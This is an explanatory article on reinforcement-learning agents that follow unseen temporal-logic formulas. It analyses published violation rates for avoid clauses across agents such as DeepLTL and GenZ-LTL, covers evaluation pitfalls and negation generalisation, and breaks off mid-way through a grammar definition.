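# Ignored avoid clauses and negation failures in agents that follow unseen temporal-logic formulas

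## What is a formula-following agent, and what counts as ignoring an avoid clause?

A formula-following agent is a program that receives its task as a formula in formal logic and acts to make that formula true. It usually controls a simulated robot or a marker on a grid. A typical task is "reach a blue zone, and stay out of yellow zones until you get there". The avoid clause is the part that forbids something, in this case entering yellow zones. Developers train the agent on many formulas and then test it, without further training, on formulas that were not in the training set, which researchers call a zero-shot setting. Several published agents of this kind head for the blue zone competently but still cross yellow zones in some attempts.

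Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *LTL2Action* that a formal language has unambiguous semantics and lets a computer generate millions of training tasks, whereas English instructions need a large hand-built training set with a reward function for each instruction. The unambiguous semantics also help researchers study disobedience, because a short program can check a record of what the agent did and determine whether it broke its instruction, and at which step.

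The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its environment, picks an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* π is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.94, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.54 now. The *value function* V(s) is the policy's expected discounted total reward starting from state s. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, and it ends with success, with failure or at a step limit. In a formula-following agent, the policy takes the task as a second input, and how the task is encoded varies considerably between agents.

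### Writing a task as a formula

A formula is built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the agent is in a yellow zone". A labelling function L returns the set of propositions that are true in the current state. This set is called an assignment, and any proposition outside it counts as false. With four colours there are 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments, but if the zones do not overlap, only five can occur (one for each colour and one for no colour). Vaezipoor and colleagues describe the labelling function as a collection of event detectors and assume that the detectors make no errors, so a recorded entry into yellow means that the agent did enter a yellow zone.

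Linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, combines such facts into statements about how events unfold. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, build every formula from this grammar, where *a* is any atomic proposition:

φ ::= true | a | φ ∧ ψ | ¬φ | X φ | φ U ψ

The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not", X means "next" and U means "until". A formula is true or false of a *trace*, an infinite sequence of assignments w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, one for each time step:

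- *a* holds if *a* belongs to w₀.
- ¬φ holds if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds if both parts do.
- X φ holds if φ holds one step later.
- φ U ψ holds if there is some step j at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every step before j.

The other operators are shorthand. "Eventually φ", written F φ, stands for true U φ. "Always φ", written G φ, stands for ¬F ¬φ, because φ always holds exactly when ¬φ never holds. "Or", written ∨, is defined from "and" and "not" in the usual way.

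The task from the opening paragraph is ¬yellow U blue. By the last clause of the definition, it requires that blue occur at some step j and that yellow not occur at any step before j. Three short traces show the possible outcomes, with ∅ marking a step at which the agent is in no zone.

- ∅, ∅, {green}, ∅, {blue}, ∅, {yellow}: satisfied, at the fifth step. The green zone was irrelevant, and the yellow one came too late to matter.
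- ∅, {yellow}, ∅, {blue}: violated, at the second step. Reaching blue afterwards repairs nothing.
- ∅, {green}, ∅, ∅, and so on to the step limit: timed out. The agent has neither reached blue nor broken the prohibition.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) reports three rates for test episodes. The success rate is the share of episodes that satisfy the formula, the violation rate is the share that break it, and the "other" rate covers the rest.

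Oddly, an agent that steps straight into the overlap between a blue and a yellow zone satisfies ¬yellow U blue, because the prohibition covers only the steps before the agent reaches blue.

### Reading the forbidden set off an automaton

An agent acting in real time needs to know what remains of the task now. LTL2Action, the agent that Vaezipoor and colleagues built, gets this from a rewriting rule called progression, which replaces the formula after every step by whatever is still outstanding. For "until", with σ the current assignment, the rule is

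prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

For ¬yellow U blue, an empty step makes blue false and ¬yellow true, so the right-hand side reduces to the original formula and the agent carries on as before. On a blue step, the first part is true, so the whole formula becomes true. On a yellow step without blue, both parts are false, so the formula becomes false. Vaezipoor and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true, −1 when it becomes false, and 0 on all other steps. The episode ends as soon as the formula becomes true or false, so in training the second trace above would have stopped at yellow.

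A Büchi automaton represents the same information as a finite graph, built in advance. The one for ¬yellow U blue needs three nodes, called *waiting*, *done* and *failed* here. The task starts in *waiting*. An assignment that contains blue moves it to *done*, one that contains yellow but not blue moves it to *failed*, and any other assignment leaves it in *waiting*. Once the task reaches *done* or *failed*, it stays there. The automaton accepts a trace if the trace visits an accepting node infinitely often. *Done* is the only accepting node, and a trace only has to reach it once because the task then stays there forever.

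The arrows out of *waiting* divide all 16 assignments into three groups. The eight that contain blue make progress, the four with yellow but not blue make the task fail, and the other four change nothing. When zones do not overlap, some of these combinations cannot occur, and removing them leaves the instruction to reach {blue} and avoid {yellow}. This pair is a reach-avoid subgoal. Its second half is the avoid set, which contains the assignments that the agent must not produce at its current stage.

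Longer tasks yield a list of these pairs, called a reach-avoid sequence, and the avoid set can change from one pair to the next. *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Qiu, Mao and Zhu, 2023) gives the example ¬black U (white ∧ (¬yellow U red)). The agent must first reach white while avoiding black, and then reach red while avoiding yellow. Once it has reached white, it may enter black. An agent that kept avoiding black but drove through yellow would violate the current avoid clause while still following an expired one.

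The definition of the avoid set varies slightly between papers. Guo and colleagues include only the assignments that lead off every accepting path, after which the formula can no longer be satisfied. Jackermeier and Abate start from a wider set, which contains every assignment that takes the automaton to some node other than the next one on the chosen path. For example, an agent following F blue ∧ F green might plan to visit blue first. Passing through green on the way doesn't violate the formula, and even completes half the task, but it departs from the plan, so green is in the wider set but not the narrower one. Jackermeier and Abate found the wider set too restrictive in practice and prune it. A claim that an agent avoids "negative assignments" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies the set. The violation rate doesn't have this problem because it refers to the formula itself.

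### Three uses of "not"

The formula ¬yellow U blue contains an until-type avoid clause, which prohibits yellow only until the agent reaches blue. The formula F blue ∧ G ¬yellow, "reach blue at some point, and never enter yellow", contains a global avoid clause, which still applies after the agent reaches blue. The first trace above, which passed through blue and entered yellow two steps later, satisfies the until formula but violates the global one.

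The automaton again has three nodes, and the arrow for yellow now leads to *failed* from both of the others. Once the agent has visited blue, the task is in an accepting node, and the agent must keep it there forever by never producing yellow. No finite stretch of avoiding yellow can prove that the agent has satisfied the formula. Vaezipoor and colleagues give the example "do not touch a blue square", which a single touch violates. When the agent reaches blue, progression turns F blue ∧ G ¬yellow into G ¬yellow, which stays the same unless yellow occurs and makes it false. It never becomes true, so under their reward rule an agent with this task could receive −1 but never 1.

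Violation rates for a global clause also depend on episode length. An agent with a 1% chance of entering yellow in any hundred steps will enter it in about 10% of thousand-step episodes and about 63% of ten-thousand-step episodes. For tasks with global clauses, Guo and colleagues run episodes ten times as long as those in training and count the share in which the agent ever enters the forbidden region. Their figures for these tasks are not directly comparable with their figures for until-type clauses, because the agent is exposed to the risk of violation for a different length of time.

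"Not" can also describe a target. F ¬yellow means "at some point, be somewhere that is not yellow", and an agent that starts outside yellow satisfies it without moving. Qiu and colleagues mention a more useful case, F (g₁ ∧ ¬g₂), which requires the agent to reach a spot that is in g₁ but not in g₂ and allows it to cross g₂ on the way. These negated goals look very much like prohibitions. G ¬yellow forbids yellow for ever, while ¬G yellow is equivalent to F ¬yellow and forbids nothing. The automaton distinguishes the two because a negated goal has an empty avoid set.

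| Use of "not" | Example | What the agent must reach | Avoid set | When the prohibition ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until-type avoid clause | ¬yellow U blue | blue | yellow | on reaching blue |
| Global avoid clause | F blue ∧ G ¬yellow | blue | yellow | never |
| Negated goal | F ¬yellow | any place outside yellow | empty | there is none |

An experiment on negated goals measures whether an agent picks the right destination. Testing whether the same agent would keep out of a forbidden place along the way requires a separate experiment.

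### The test worlds and the agents

Most of the evidence comes from two small simulated worlds, both of which Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced in their present form.

LetterWorld is a grid of 7 × 7 squares. Twelve letters, *a* to *l*, each occupy two squares chosen at random, and the other 25 squares are blank. The agent sees the whole grid, centred on itself, and moves one square up, down, left or right. If it walks off one edge, it reappears at the opposite one. Each letter is a proposition that is true when the agent stands on that letter, so at most one proposition is true at a time. An episode lasts at most 75 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.94.

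ZoneEnv is closer to robotics. A small robot moves about a walled plane with eight circular zones, two in each of four colours, and the simulator places the robot and zones at random in each episode. The agent has continuous control over steering and acceleration. It has no map and relies on simulated lidar, which gives distances to the coloured zones in many directions, and on readings such as its own speed and acceleration. Here γ is 0.998 and the limit is 1,000 steps. In Jackermeier and Abate's version, which Guo and colleagues adapted, touching a wall ends the episode, which counts as "other" if the agent had not yet satisfied or broken its formula. The colours are usually blue, green, magenta and yellow, though Qiu and colleagues use yellow, white, red and jet black.

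The two worlds make avoidance difficult in different ways. In LetterWorld, the agent moves as it chooses and can see the forbidden squares. In the other, the robot has momentum and can slide into a yellow zone even while turning away from it.

Five agents recur in the comparisons, and what separates them most is the form in which the task reaches the policy.

- LTL2Action (2021), by Vaezipoor and colleagues, gives the policy the observation together with the whole remaining formula, which a neural network encodes from the formula's syntax tree.
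- GCRL-LTL (2023), by Qiu and colleagues, gives the policy one goal proposition at a time, which a graph search over the automaton selects.
- DeepLTL (2024), by Jackermeier and Abate, gives the policy a reach-avoid sequence.
- RAD-embeddings (2024), by Yalcinkaya and colleagues, gives the policy a learned numerical summary of a deterministic finite automaton, a simpler relative of the Büchi automaton that can express only tasks with a finite end.
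- GenZ-LTL (2025), by Guo and colleagues, gives the policy a single reach-avoid subgoal and trains it to treat the avoid set as a requirement.

The field includes work beyond these five, such as the more recent *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026), which tackles the same problem.

### Why an agent enters a forbidden zone

Suppose that one of these agents, with the task ¬yellow U blue, drives into yellow. There are at least three quite different explanations.

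The agent may not respond to the clause at all. It would take the same path if ¬yellow were removed from its input or if yellow were replaced with green. Vaezipoor and colleagues built such an agent as a baseline. It never receives the formula, so it can only learn whatever behaviour earns the most reward across all tasks. Agents can also become unresponsive to instructions without anyone intending it. *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, a study of agents that play games through written descriptions and commands, found that leading agents performed almost the same with or without the game's instructions.

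The agent may also respond to the clause but misread it. For example, a policy that had learned to treat every colour in the formula as a place to visit would drive to yellow because the formula contains ¬yellow. An agent could also misread the clause more subtly, by applying one stage's avoid set during another or continuing past blue as if a global clause had lapsed.

The last possibility is that the agent reads the clause correctly but steers badly. It tries to go around yellow, misjudges its speed and clips the edge. A related failure occurs when the plan leaves no good route. Jackermeier and Abate designed a ZoneEnv layout to show this, with the task ¬blue U (green ∨ yellow) ∧ F magenta. The agent could go to either green or yellow first, and yellow was safer. GCRL-LTL's graph search chose green without taking ¬blue into account, although the same agent does take prohibitions into account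 once it is driving. The result looks like bad steering, but it is closer to a failure to respond, confined to the component that picks the destination. The three explanations may therefore apply to parts of an agent as well as to the whole.

Some recorded failures are unavoidable. Guo and colleagues define a feasible set as the states from which at least one policy can reach the goal without a violation. An agent that starts outside this set will fail however well it reads the formula and steers.

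A violation count does not distinguish these cases. Three agents could each break the clause in 20 episodes out of 100, one because it is indifferent to the clause, one because it sometimes inverts it, and one because it corners too fast. Comparing each agent's behavior on identical layouts with and without the clause would distinguish them. The indifferent agent enters yellow equally often under ¬yellow U blue and under F blue. The agent that inverts the clause should enter yellow more often when the clause is present. The agent that corners too fast should enter it less often when the clause is present, though still sometimes, and less often still if the experimenter shrinks the zones.

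Low violation rates are hard to interpret for a similar reason. An agent that drives in circles until the time limit has a violation rate of zero. In LetterWorld, an agent that ignores the avoid clause can also have a low rate. Suppose the task is ¬a U b and the agent takes the shortest route to the nearer *b*, regardless of *a*. On a wrapping 7 × 7 grid, it crosses fewer than two squares on the way, on average, and each has roughly a 4% chance of being an *a*, so it breaks the clause in about 7% of episodes. A measured rate of 7% on this task would therefore be no evidence that the agent had taken the prohibition into account, whereas the same rate on a task with four or five prohibitions in a row would be fairly good evidence that it had. Guo and colleagues address the problem in one of their experiments by placing the forbidden zone directly between the robot and its goal, where an agent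 that ignores the clause will usually drive into it.

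## How often do agents break the avoid clauses of unseen formulas?

Agents break the avoid clauses in almost none to about half of episodes, depending on the agent and the formula. In the widest comparison, Guo and colleagues trained five agents for 15 million steps and tested them on sixteen finite tasks, eight in LetterWorld (φ1 to φ8) and eight in ZoneEnv (φ9 to φ16). They took half of the formulas from Jackermeier and Abate and wrote the other half to be harder, with longer sequences and more propositions under a "not". Each figure averages five separately trained copies of an agent (seeds), with 100 episodes per copy.

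The table gives mean violation rates on the harder formulas, and success and violation rates for the two on which LTL2Action did worst:

- φ8: ¬(f ∨ g) U (a ∧ (¬b U c) ∧ F (d ∧ (¬e U f)))
- φ15: ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ (¬green U (yellow ∧ F (green ∧ (¬blue U magenta)))))

In φ8, for example, the agent must reach *a* without touching *f* or *g*, then reach *c* without touching *b*, and at some point get from *d* to *f* without touching *e*.

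| Agent | Mean violation rate, φ5–φ8 | φ8: success / violation | Mean violation rate, φ13–φ16 | φ15: success / violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.08 / 0.49 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.70 / ≈0.08 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.07 | 0.76 / 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.02 |
| DeepLTL | 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.78 / 0.12 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.00 | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 / 0.01 |

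The GCRL-LTL violation rate for φ15 is an estimate from that agent's mean over four formulas. The published ZoneEnv mean for LTL2Action looks slightly off, since the four rates it summarizes average 0.13.

On φ15, LTL2Action finished the task in 8% of episodes and violated the formula in 49%. Violations therefore made up about six in seven of the episodes with either outcome.

### Most of the harder formulas cannot be broken

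The means understate how often agents break avoid clauses. For example, φ1, which is F (a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d, requires the agent to go at some point from an *a* to *c* without touching *b*, and also to visit *d*. If the agent touches *b* on the way to *c*, it can return to an *a* and try again. No finite record of its moves can make the formula false, so a correct count of violations is zero whatever the agent does.

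The same is true of any task of the form "at some point, do the following", provided the agent can still do it. Five of the eight harder formulas (φ5, φ6, φ13, φ14 and φ16) have this form. That leaves φ7 and φ8 in LetterWorld and φ15 in ZoneEnv. Averaged over φ7 and φ8, the violation rate is 0.40 instead of 0.20 for LTL2Action, 0.15 instead of 0.07 for RAD-embeddings, and about 0.03 for DeepLTL. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL's mean of 0.03 comes entirely from φ15, where it entered a forbidden zone and ruined the task in about one episode in eight.

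GCRL-LTL has a violation rate of 0.15 on φ6 and 0.11 on φ14, although neither formula can be violated in finite time. This may be because its evaluation code counts any breach of the agent's current subgoal as a violation, which would be a stricter test than the other agents faced. LTL2Action has the same problem to a lesser degree, with rates of 0.01 or 0.02 on the three ZoneEnv formulas that cannot be violated in finite time. The GCRL-LTL figures are therefore hard to compare with the rest of the table.

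Comparing two ZoneEnv formulas helps to separate the difficulty of a task from the tendency to break its avoid clause. The easier formula φ10, ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green), opens with the same prohibition as φ15 and then requires only a visit to green. LTL2Action violated φ10 in 38% of episodes and φ15 in 49%, while DeepLTL violated them in 9% and 12%. LTL2Action's success rate fell from 0.39 on φ10 to 0.08 on φ15. The extra stages of φ15 eliminated most of LTL2Action's successes but added fairly little to either agent's violations, which suggests that many of the violations happen before the agent reaches blue.

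### What would an agent blind to the clause score?

Nobody has measured how often an agent that ignored these clauses would break them by accident. The earlier LetterWorld estimate gives a rough baseline of about 7% for one forbidden letter and a shortest route. Formula φ8 forbids two letters on its first leg, which raises the estimate to about 14%.

DeepLTL broke φ8 in 2% of episodes. Its successful runs averaged 11.2 steps, and the shortest routes through four randomly placed letters would take about 11, so it did not avoid violations by taking long detours. Because it moved this directly and still rarely broke the formula, it must have been responding to the avoid clause.

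LTL2Action differs because it wanders. Its successful runs on φ8 averaged 37.5 steps. If it spent a quarter of those looking for *a*, it crossed about eight squares first, each with roughly a 9% chance of being *f* or *g*. A blind agent on such a route would break the clause about half the time, close to LTL2Action's measured rate of 47%. On the shorter formula φ2, F d ∧ (¬f U (d ∧ F b)), a blind agent would violate the clause in a little over a third of episodes by the same estimate, but LTL2Action did so in only 14%. RAD-embeddings also takes long routes, but its 13% violation rate on φ8 is well below the roughly 40% expected of a blind agent taking as many steps.

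So LTL2Action probably responds to a single "not" in a short formula, but its results on a long one are hard to distinguish from those of an agent that ignores avoid clauses. These estimates are crude because they use step counts from successful episodes only, and a wandering agent revisits squares, which lowers its chance of meeting a new forbidden letter. They are good enough to show that DeepLTL doesn't ignore the avoid clauses in φ8, where the gap is sevenfold, but not to show that LTL2Action does.

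### Success rates mislead in both directions

Many papers in this field report only success rates, which don't distinguish violations from timeouts. LTL2Action succeeded on φ1 in 51% of episodes and violated it in none, so every failure was a timeout. A reader who saw only the success rate might think the agent broke its instructions about half the time. The absence of violations doesn't show that the agent was careful, however, because φ1 cannot be violated and the agent may have touched *b* repeatedly.

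A higher success rate can also go with more violations. On φ15, DeepLTL succeeded in 78% of episodes and RAD-embeddings in 62%, but DeepLTL violated the formula about six times as often (12% of episodes against 2%). RAD-embeddings failed mostly by running out of time. If entering a magenta or yellow zone did real damage, RAD-embeddings would be the better choice on this task.

Guo and colleagues replaced the simple ZoneEnv robot with a four-legged one that must coordinate eight joint torques, and retrained DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL on it. DeepLTL mostly failed to learn to walk well enough to finish any task. On φ13, its success and violation rates were both 0.00. On φ15, where a violation is possible, it also never succeeded, but it still broke the formula by entering forbidden zones in 39% of episodes.

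GenZ-LTL learned to walk and kept a mean success rate above 0.9, but its violation rate rose from 0.02 to 0.09 on φ10 and from 0.01 to 0.08 on φ15. The formulas and training method were unchanged, and the main difference was the agent's body, so the increase seems to come from poorer steering rather than a failure to interpret the avoid clause.

### Prohibitions that never end

Violation rates are much higher when the prohibition is global and the episode is long. Guo and colleagues tested three of the agents on tasks that repeat for ever, in episodes of 750 steps in LetterWorld and 10,000 in ZoneEnv. They left out RAD-embeddings and LTL2Action, which can handle only tasks with a finite end. Two of the ZoneEnv tasks were:

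- ψ4: GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta)
- ψ5: GF blue ∧ GF yellow ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬magenta

GF means "again and again, for ever". Under ψ5 the agent must keep visiting blue, yellow and green, in any order, and never enter magenta. A cycle is one round of the required colours. The table gives the violation rate, the average number of cycles in episodes without a violation, and a risk per cycle calculated from those two figures.

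| Agent | ψ4: violation rate | ψ4: cycles | ψ4: risk per cycle | ψ5: violation rate | ψ5: cycles | ψ5: risk per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL | 0.39 | 30.0 | 1.6% | 0.38 | 15.7 | 3.0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.37 | 30.0 | 1.5% | 0.40 | 14.6 | 3.4% |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.07 | 55.2 | 0.13% | 0.03 | 32.8 | 0.09% |

The calculation for DeepLTL on ψ5 goes as follows. Let p be the chance of entering magenta during one cycle. If p is the same in every cycle, and cycles are independent of each other, then the chance of getting through n cycles cleanly is (1 − p)ⁿ. DeepLTL got through about 15.7 cycles cleanly in 62% of episodes, so

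p = 1 − 0.62^(1/15.7) ≈ 0.03

A 3% risk per cycle would be easy to miss in a short test, but over sixteen cycles it causes a violation in more than a third of episodes. The raw rates also understate GenZ-LTL's advantage, because it completes twice as many cycles in the same time. Its risk per cycle on ψ5 is about one thirtieth of DeepLTL's.

Neither assumption is quite right. The zones stay put during an episode, so a robot that has found a clean loop will probably repeat it, while one whose loop passes close to magenta takes the same risk every time round. In the extreme case, the layout would determine within the first cycle or two whether the robot violates the formula, and later cycles would add no risk. Some risk almost certainly does accumulate over cycles, though, because otherwise DeepLTL would have to violate ψ5 in nearly 38% of first cycles. Its worst rate on the finite ZoneEnv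 formulas, which demand a similar amount of driving, was 12%.

The published results give only the share of episodes with a violation, not the time of each one. Those times would show how much the violations depend on the layout rather than on a constant risk in every cycle. If the risk were a constant 3% per cycle, about half of the violations would come after the seventh cycle. If the layout determines whether the agent violates the clause, nearly all would come near the start.

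DeepLTL's ψ5 rate also varies between trained copies, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across seeds. A copy one standard deviation below the mean would have a risk per cycle of about 1%, and a copy one above would have about 6%, so the 3% describes an average over quite different agents.

Agents broke avoid clauses less often when the task required less movement or the world was simpler. Task ψ6 requires the robot to settle in yellow permanently and never enter any other colour. DeepLTL violated it in 13% of episodes and GCRL-LTL in 14%. On three repeating tasks in LetterWorld, violation rates were 4% to 9% for DeepLTL, 18% to 30% for GCRL-LTL, and 0% on all three for GenZ-LTL.

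### Longer chains and more crowded maps

In ZoneEnv, Guo and colleagues chained one to five reach-avoid stages, each forbidding two of the four colours, and doubled the time limit. GenZ-LTL's violation rate stayed close to zero as the chains grew and was lower than the other agents' rates. On three-stage chains, it succeeded in 96% of episodes and violated an avoid clause in 2%. When the researchers added colours not seen in training, up to ten colours in all, its violation rate stayed at 2% or 3%.

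In LetterWorld, Jackermeier and Abate tested agents on six-stage chains of the form ¬p₁ U (p₂ ∧ (¬p₃ U (p₄ ∧ …))), twice the length of anything DeepLTL had trained on. DeepLTL succeeded in 95% of episodes, GCRL-LTL in 62% and LTL2Action in 13%.

These chains are a weaker test of avoidance than they appear, because an agent can recover from breaking a nested clause. Under ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)), an agent that reaches *b* and then touches *c* has broken the inner clause, but it can return to a *b*, restart that stage and still satisfy the formula, as long as it has never touched *a*. By the estimate used above, an agent that ignored all six avoid clauses would complete a six-stage chain without a breach about 64% of the time. If it also retried after each inner breach, as an automaton tracking the task would prompt it to do, it could succeed in roughly 90% of episodes, time permitting. DeepLTL's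 95% is only slightly higher. The other two agents score below this 90% estimate, so they must be failing in additional ways, but success rates alone can't show which.

DeepLTL's success seems to depend more on how many things it must avoid at once than on the size of the formula. Jackermeier and Abate report that it succeeded in 82% of episodes on ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g), which forbids five letters before the first goal, compared with 98% on a formula whose automaton has 656 nodes. An agent that ignored the prohibition and took the shortest route to *f* would hit one of the ten forbidden squares roughly 30% of the time, so it would succeed in about 70% of episodes. DeepLTL's failure rate of 18% is lower but still more than half of that agent's, and some of its failures may be timeouts.

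Guo and colleagues also varied the map. On one-stage tasks such as (¬blue ∧ ¬green) U yellow, they tested zone sizes between 0.2 and 0.6 (the default is 0.4) and, separately, between one and five zones of each forbidden colour. All the agents they compared got worse as the map became more crowded, but GenZ-LTL had the lowest violation rate and the highest success rate throughout.

However, a rise in violations with zone size does not identify the cause. An agent that ignores the avoid clause will enter larger zones more often, but so will one that corners too fast, and the largest zones may leave no safe route in some layouts.

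### How far to trust the figures

The main table comes from the group that built GenZ-LTL, the top-performing agent. Guo and colleagues used the official code for the other agents, which is good practice, but developers generally know their own method best and have the most reason to tune it.

Guo and colleagues' results for DeepLTL can be checked against those of Jackermeier and Abate, who built it, because the two papers share eight formulas. On F (a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d, Jackermeier and Abate report a success rate of 1.00, and Guo and colleagues report 0.87. On the other three shared LetterWorld formulas, Guo and colleagues' figures are lower by 7, 11 and 16 percentage points. On the four shared ZoneEnv formulas, the two papers' figures differ by at most 2 points.

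The way the agents choose their actions probably explains this pattern. Stochastic execution draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities, while deterministic execution always takes the policy's central choice. Guo and colleagues used deterministic execution everywhere and note that Jackermeier and Abate used stochastic execution in LetterWorld.

Whether an agent acts deterministically or stochastically makes a large difference in a grid. A deterministic agent without memory that returns to a square at the same stage of its task will repeat the same moves until time runs out, while a stochastic agent eventually leaves the loop. DeepLTL failed 13% of the time on the shared formula, and every failure was a timeout, which fits this explanation.

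Guo and colleagues ran DeepLTL in LetterWorld with deterministic and stochastic execution and found that stochastic execution raised both its success rate and its violation rate. They call this trade-off unacceptable where safety matters and argue against stochastic evaluation in general. One counterargument is that the training method produced a stochastic policy, and removing its randomness creates loops that are weak evidence of whether the agent understood its task. The violation rate depends on both the agent and how it is run, so results are hard to compare when papers don't report the execution mode.

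Deterministic execution doesn't explain the differences between the two papers' results for LTL2Action. In ZoneEnv, its success rate on φ10 is 0.69 in one paper and 0.39 in the other, while on φ11 it is 0.66 in the first and 0.82 in the second. Its results vary so much between seeds that two sets of five seeds could differ this much by chance.

The same variation makes the violation rates imprecise. Each rate comes from 100 episodes from each of five copies, and because the results vary between copies, these are not 500 independent data points. If the published spreads are standard deviations across seeds, the 95% interval is about 0.12 to 0.86 for LTL2Action's rate on φ15 and about 0.08 to 0.68 for DeepLTL's rate on ψ5. The interval for DeepLTL's rate on φ15 is narrower, at about 0.06 to 0.18. The ranking of GenZ-LTL above DeepLTL on these tasks is fairly secure, but the size of the gap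 is uncertain.

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) extends the tests to 19 environment variants, including moving zones and a robot arm, and runs the same five agents. But it also comes from the GenZ-LTL group, so it is not an independent check.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, from the Oxford group behind DeepLTL, introduces another agent, StructLTL, and also compares GenZ-LTL with DeepLTL. On two of its finite formulas, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 92% and 97% of episodes and DeepLTL in 87% and 96%, a narrower lead than in the GenZ-LTL paper. On two repeating tasks, GenZ-LTL completed about twice and 1.7 times as many cycles as DeepLTL, so a rival group has confirmed its speed. The comparison scores finite tasks by success and repeating ones by completed cycles, so it does not confirm the violation rates.

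The most careful re-examination so far is also from Oxford. In *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) rebuilt six agents in a single framework because differences in code, test tasks and scoring had made earlier results difficult to compare. They treat each trained copy as one data point and report 95% intervals over copies. They find that agents that can plan across a whole task struggle as the number of propositions grows, while those that cope with many propositions plan only one subgoal ahead and depend on environment-specific simplifications of the observations. Their three research questions concern task satisfaction, planning ahead and the number of propositions, not how often agents break a prohibition. The violation rates in this section therefore come almost entirely from one group's measurements.

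### The control that would identify an ignored clause

The comparison on identical layouts with and without the clause, which would separate an ignored clause from clumsy driving, becomes stronger with a colour swap added. The experimenter then runs the same trained agent on three formulas:

- ¬yellow U blue, the original task;
- F blue, with the clause removed;
- ¬green U blue, with the forbidden colour swapped for another that the agent knows from training.

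In each case the experimenter records whether the agent enters yellow before it reaches blue. Over several hundred layouts, the drop in yellow entries from the second formula, which lacks the avoid clause, to the first, which includes it, measures how much the clause changes the agent's behaviour. The swapped version is needed because removing the clause also makes the formula shorter and simpler, which might alter the agent's route for reasons unrelated to yellow. The formulas ¬yellow U blue and ¬green U blue have the same shape, so a difference between them can only come from which colour the agent has been told to avoid.

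None of the studies described here reports this control. Guo and colleagues observe that replacing blue with red makes the other agents fail, but those agents had not trained on red, so the observation concerns unfamiliar vocabulary rather than whether they obey a prohibition they know. Their test with the forbidden zone directly between robot and goal comes closer, but it has no version without the avoid clause. Jackermeier and Abate's layout that penalises careless planning also has no such version.

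Compute time is not much of an obstacle. On consumer hardware, Jackermeier and colleagues can train ten copies of DeepLTL for ZoneEnv in 8.2 minutes, compared with 14.0 hours for the original code, and ten copies of GenZ-LTL in 3.7 minutes, compared with 13.4 hours. The control requires no new training method, only a second and third run of each test episode with a different formula.

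## Do agents learn what "not" means, or only the negated instructions they were trained on?

A person who understands "not wood" and knows what iron is will also understand "not iron". Cognitive scientists call this ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts *systematic generalisation*. An agent can obey every negated instruction in its training set without this ability, because it can learn each instruction separately, as if "not wood" were a single word. Its failure to generalise becomes visible when a test formula negates something it has only seen as a goal.

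Experiments suggest that agents can learn a meaning of "not" that partly generalizes to negated instructions they weren't trained on. How well it generalizes depends on how many things the agent has seen negated, when training stops, and how its network processes images. Most of the clear evidence is about negated goals, and much less is about avoid clauses.

### Held-out words in a simulated room

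In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested negation in a simulated 3D room containing two objects. When told to "find a box", the agent earned a reward for approaching the box and fixing its gaze on it, and when told to "find not a box", for finding the other object. It trained on "find x" with every object, but on the negated form with only some of them. The researchers then tested it on negated instructions for eight objects it had never seen negated, including a teddy, a cushion and a racket.

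| Objects negated in training | Accuracy on trained negations | Accuracy on held-out negations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The agent that trained on six negated objects did worse than chance, which is an accuracy of 0.5 when choosing between two objects. When told to find something that was not a racket, it was more likely to go to the racket than to the other object. The difficulty was specific to negation. In a separate experiment, the same kind of agent achieved near-perfect accuracy when lifting objects that it had only practised finding.

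Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent learned "not x" as a name for the set of training objects other than x, which would explain why the phrase meant little to it when x was new. Another probable reason the score fell below 0.5 is that the word "racket" had appeared only in instructions to go to the racket. An agent that always ignored "not" would score zero, and one that ignored it in a fifth of episodes and guessed in the rest would score 0.40. By the same arithmetic, a score of 0.78 corresponds to applying "not" correctly in 56% of episodes and guessing in the rest, so the agent was still fairly unreliable at applying "not" even after training on 100 negated objects.

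The trend is clear, but its cause is less clear because the kind of object changed along with the number. The set of 100 objects is largely a different collection from the set of 40, with much more furniture and many more appliances. The published table also doesn't show how much results varied across training runs.

### Learning "not" from six objects

If an agent needed 100 examples for every logical operator, it could only learn "not" in rich environments. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether about six would do. They wrote their instructions in a small language called task temporal logic, or TTL:

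T ::= α | α ~ | α ∨ α

φ ::= T | φ ; φ | φ ∪ φ

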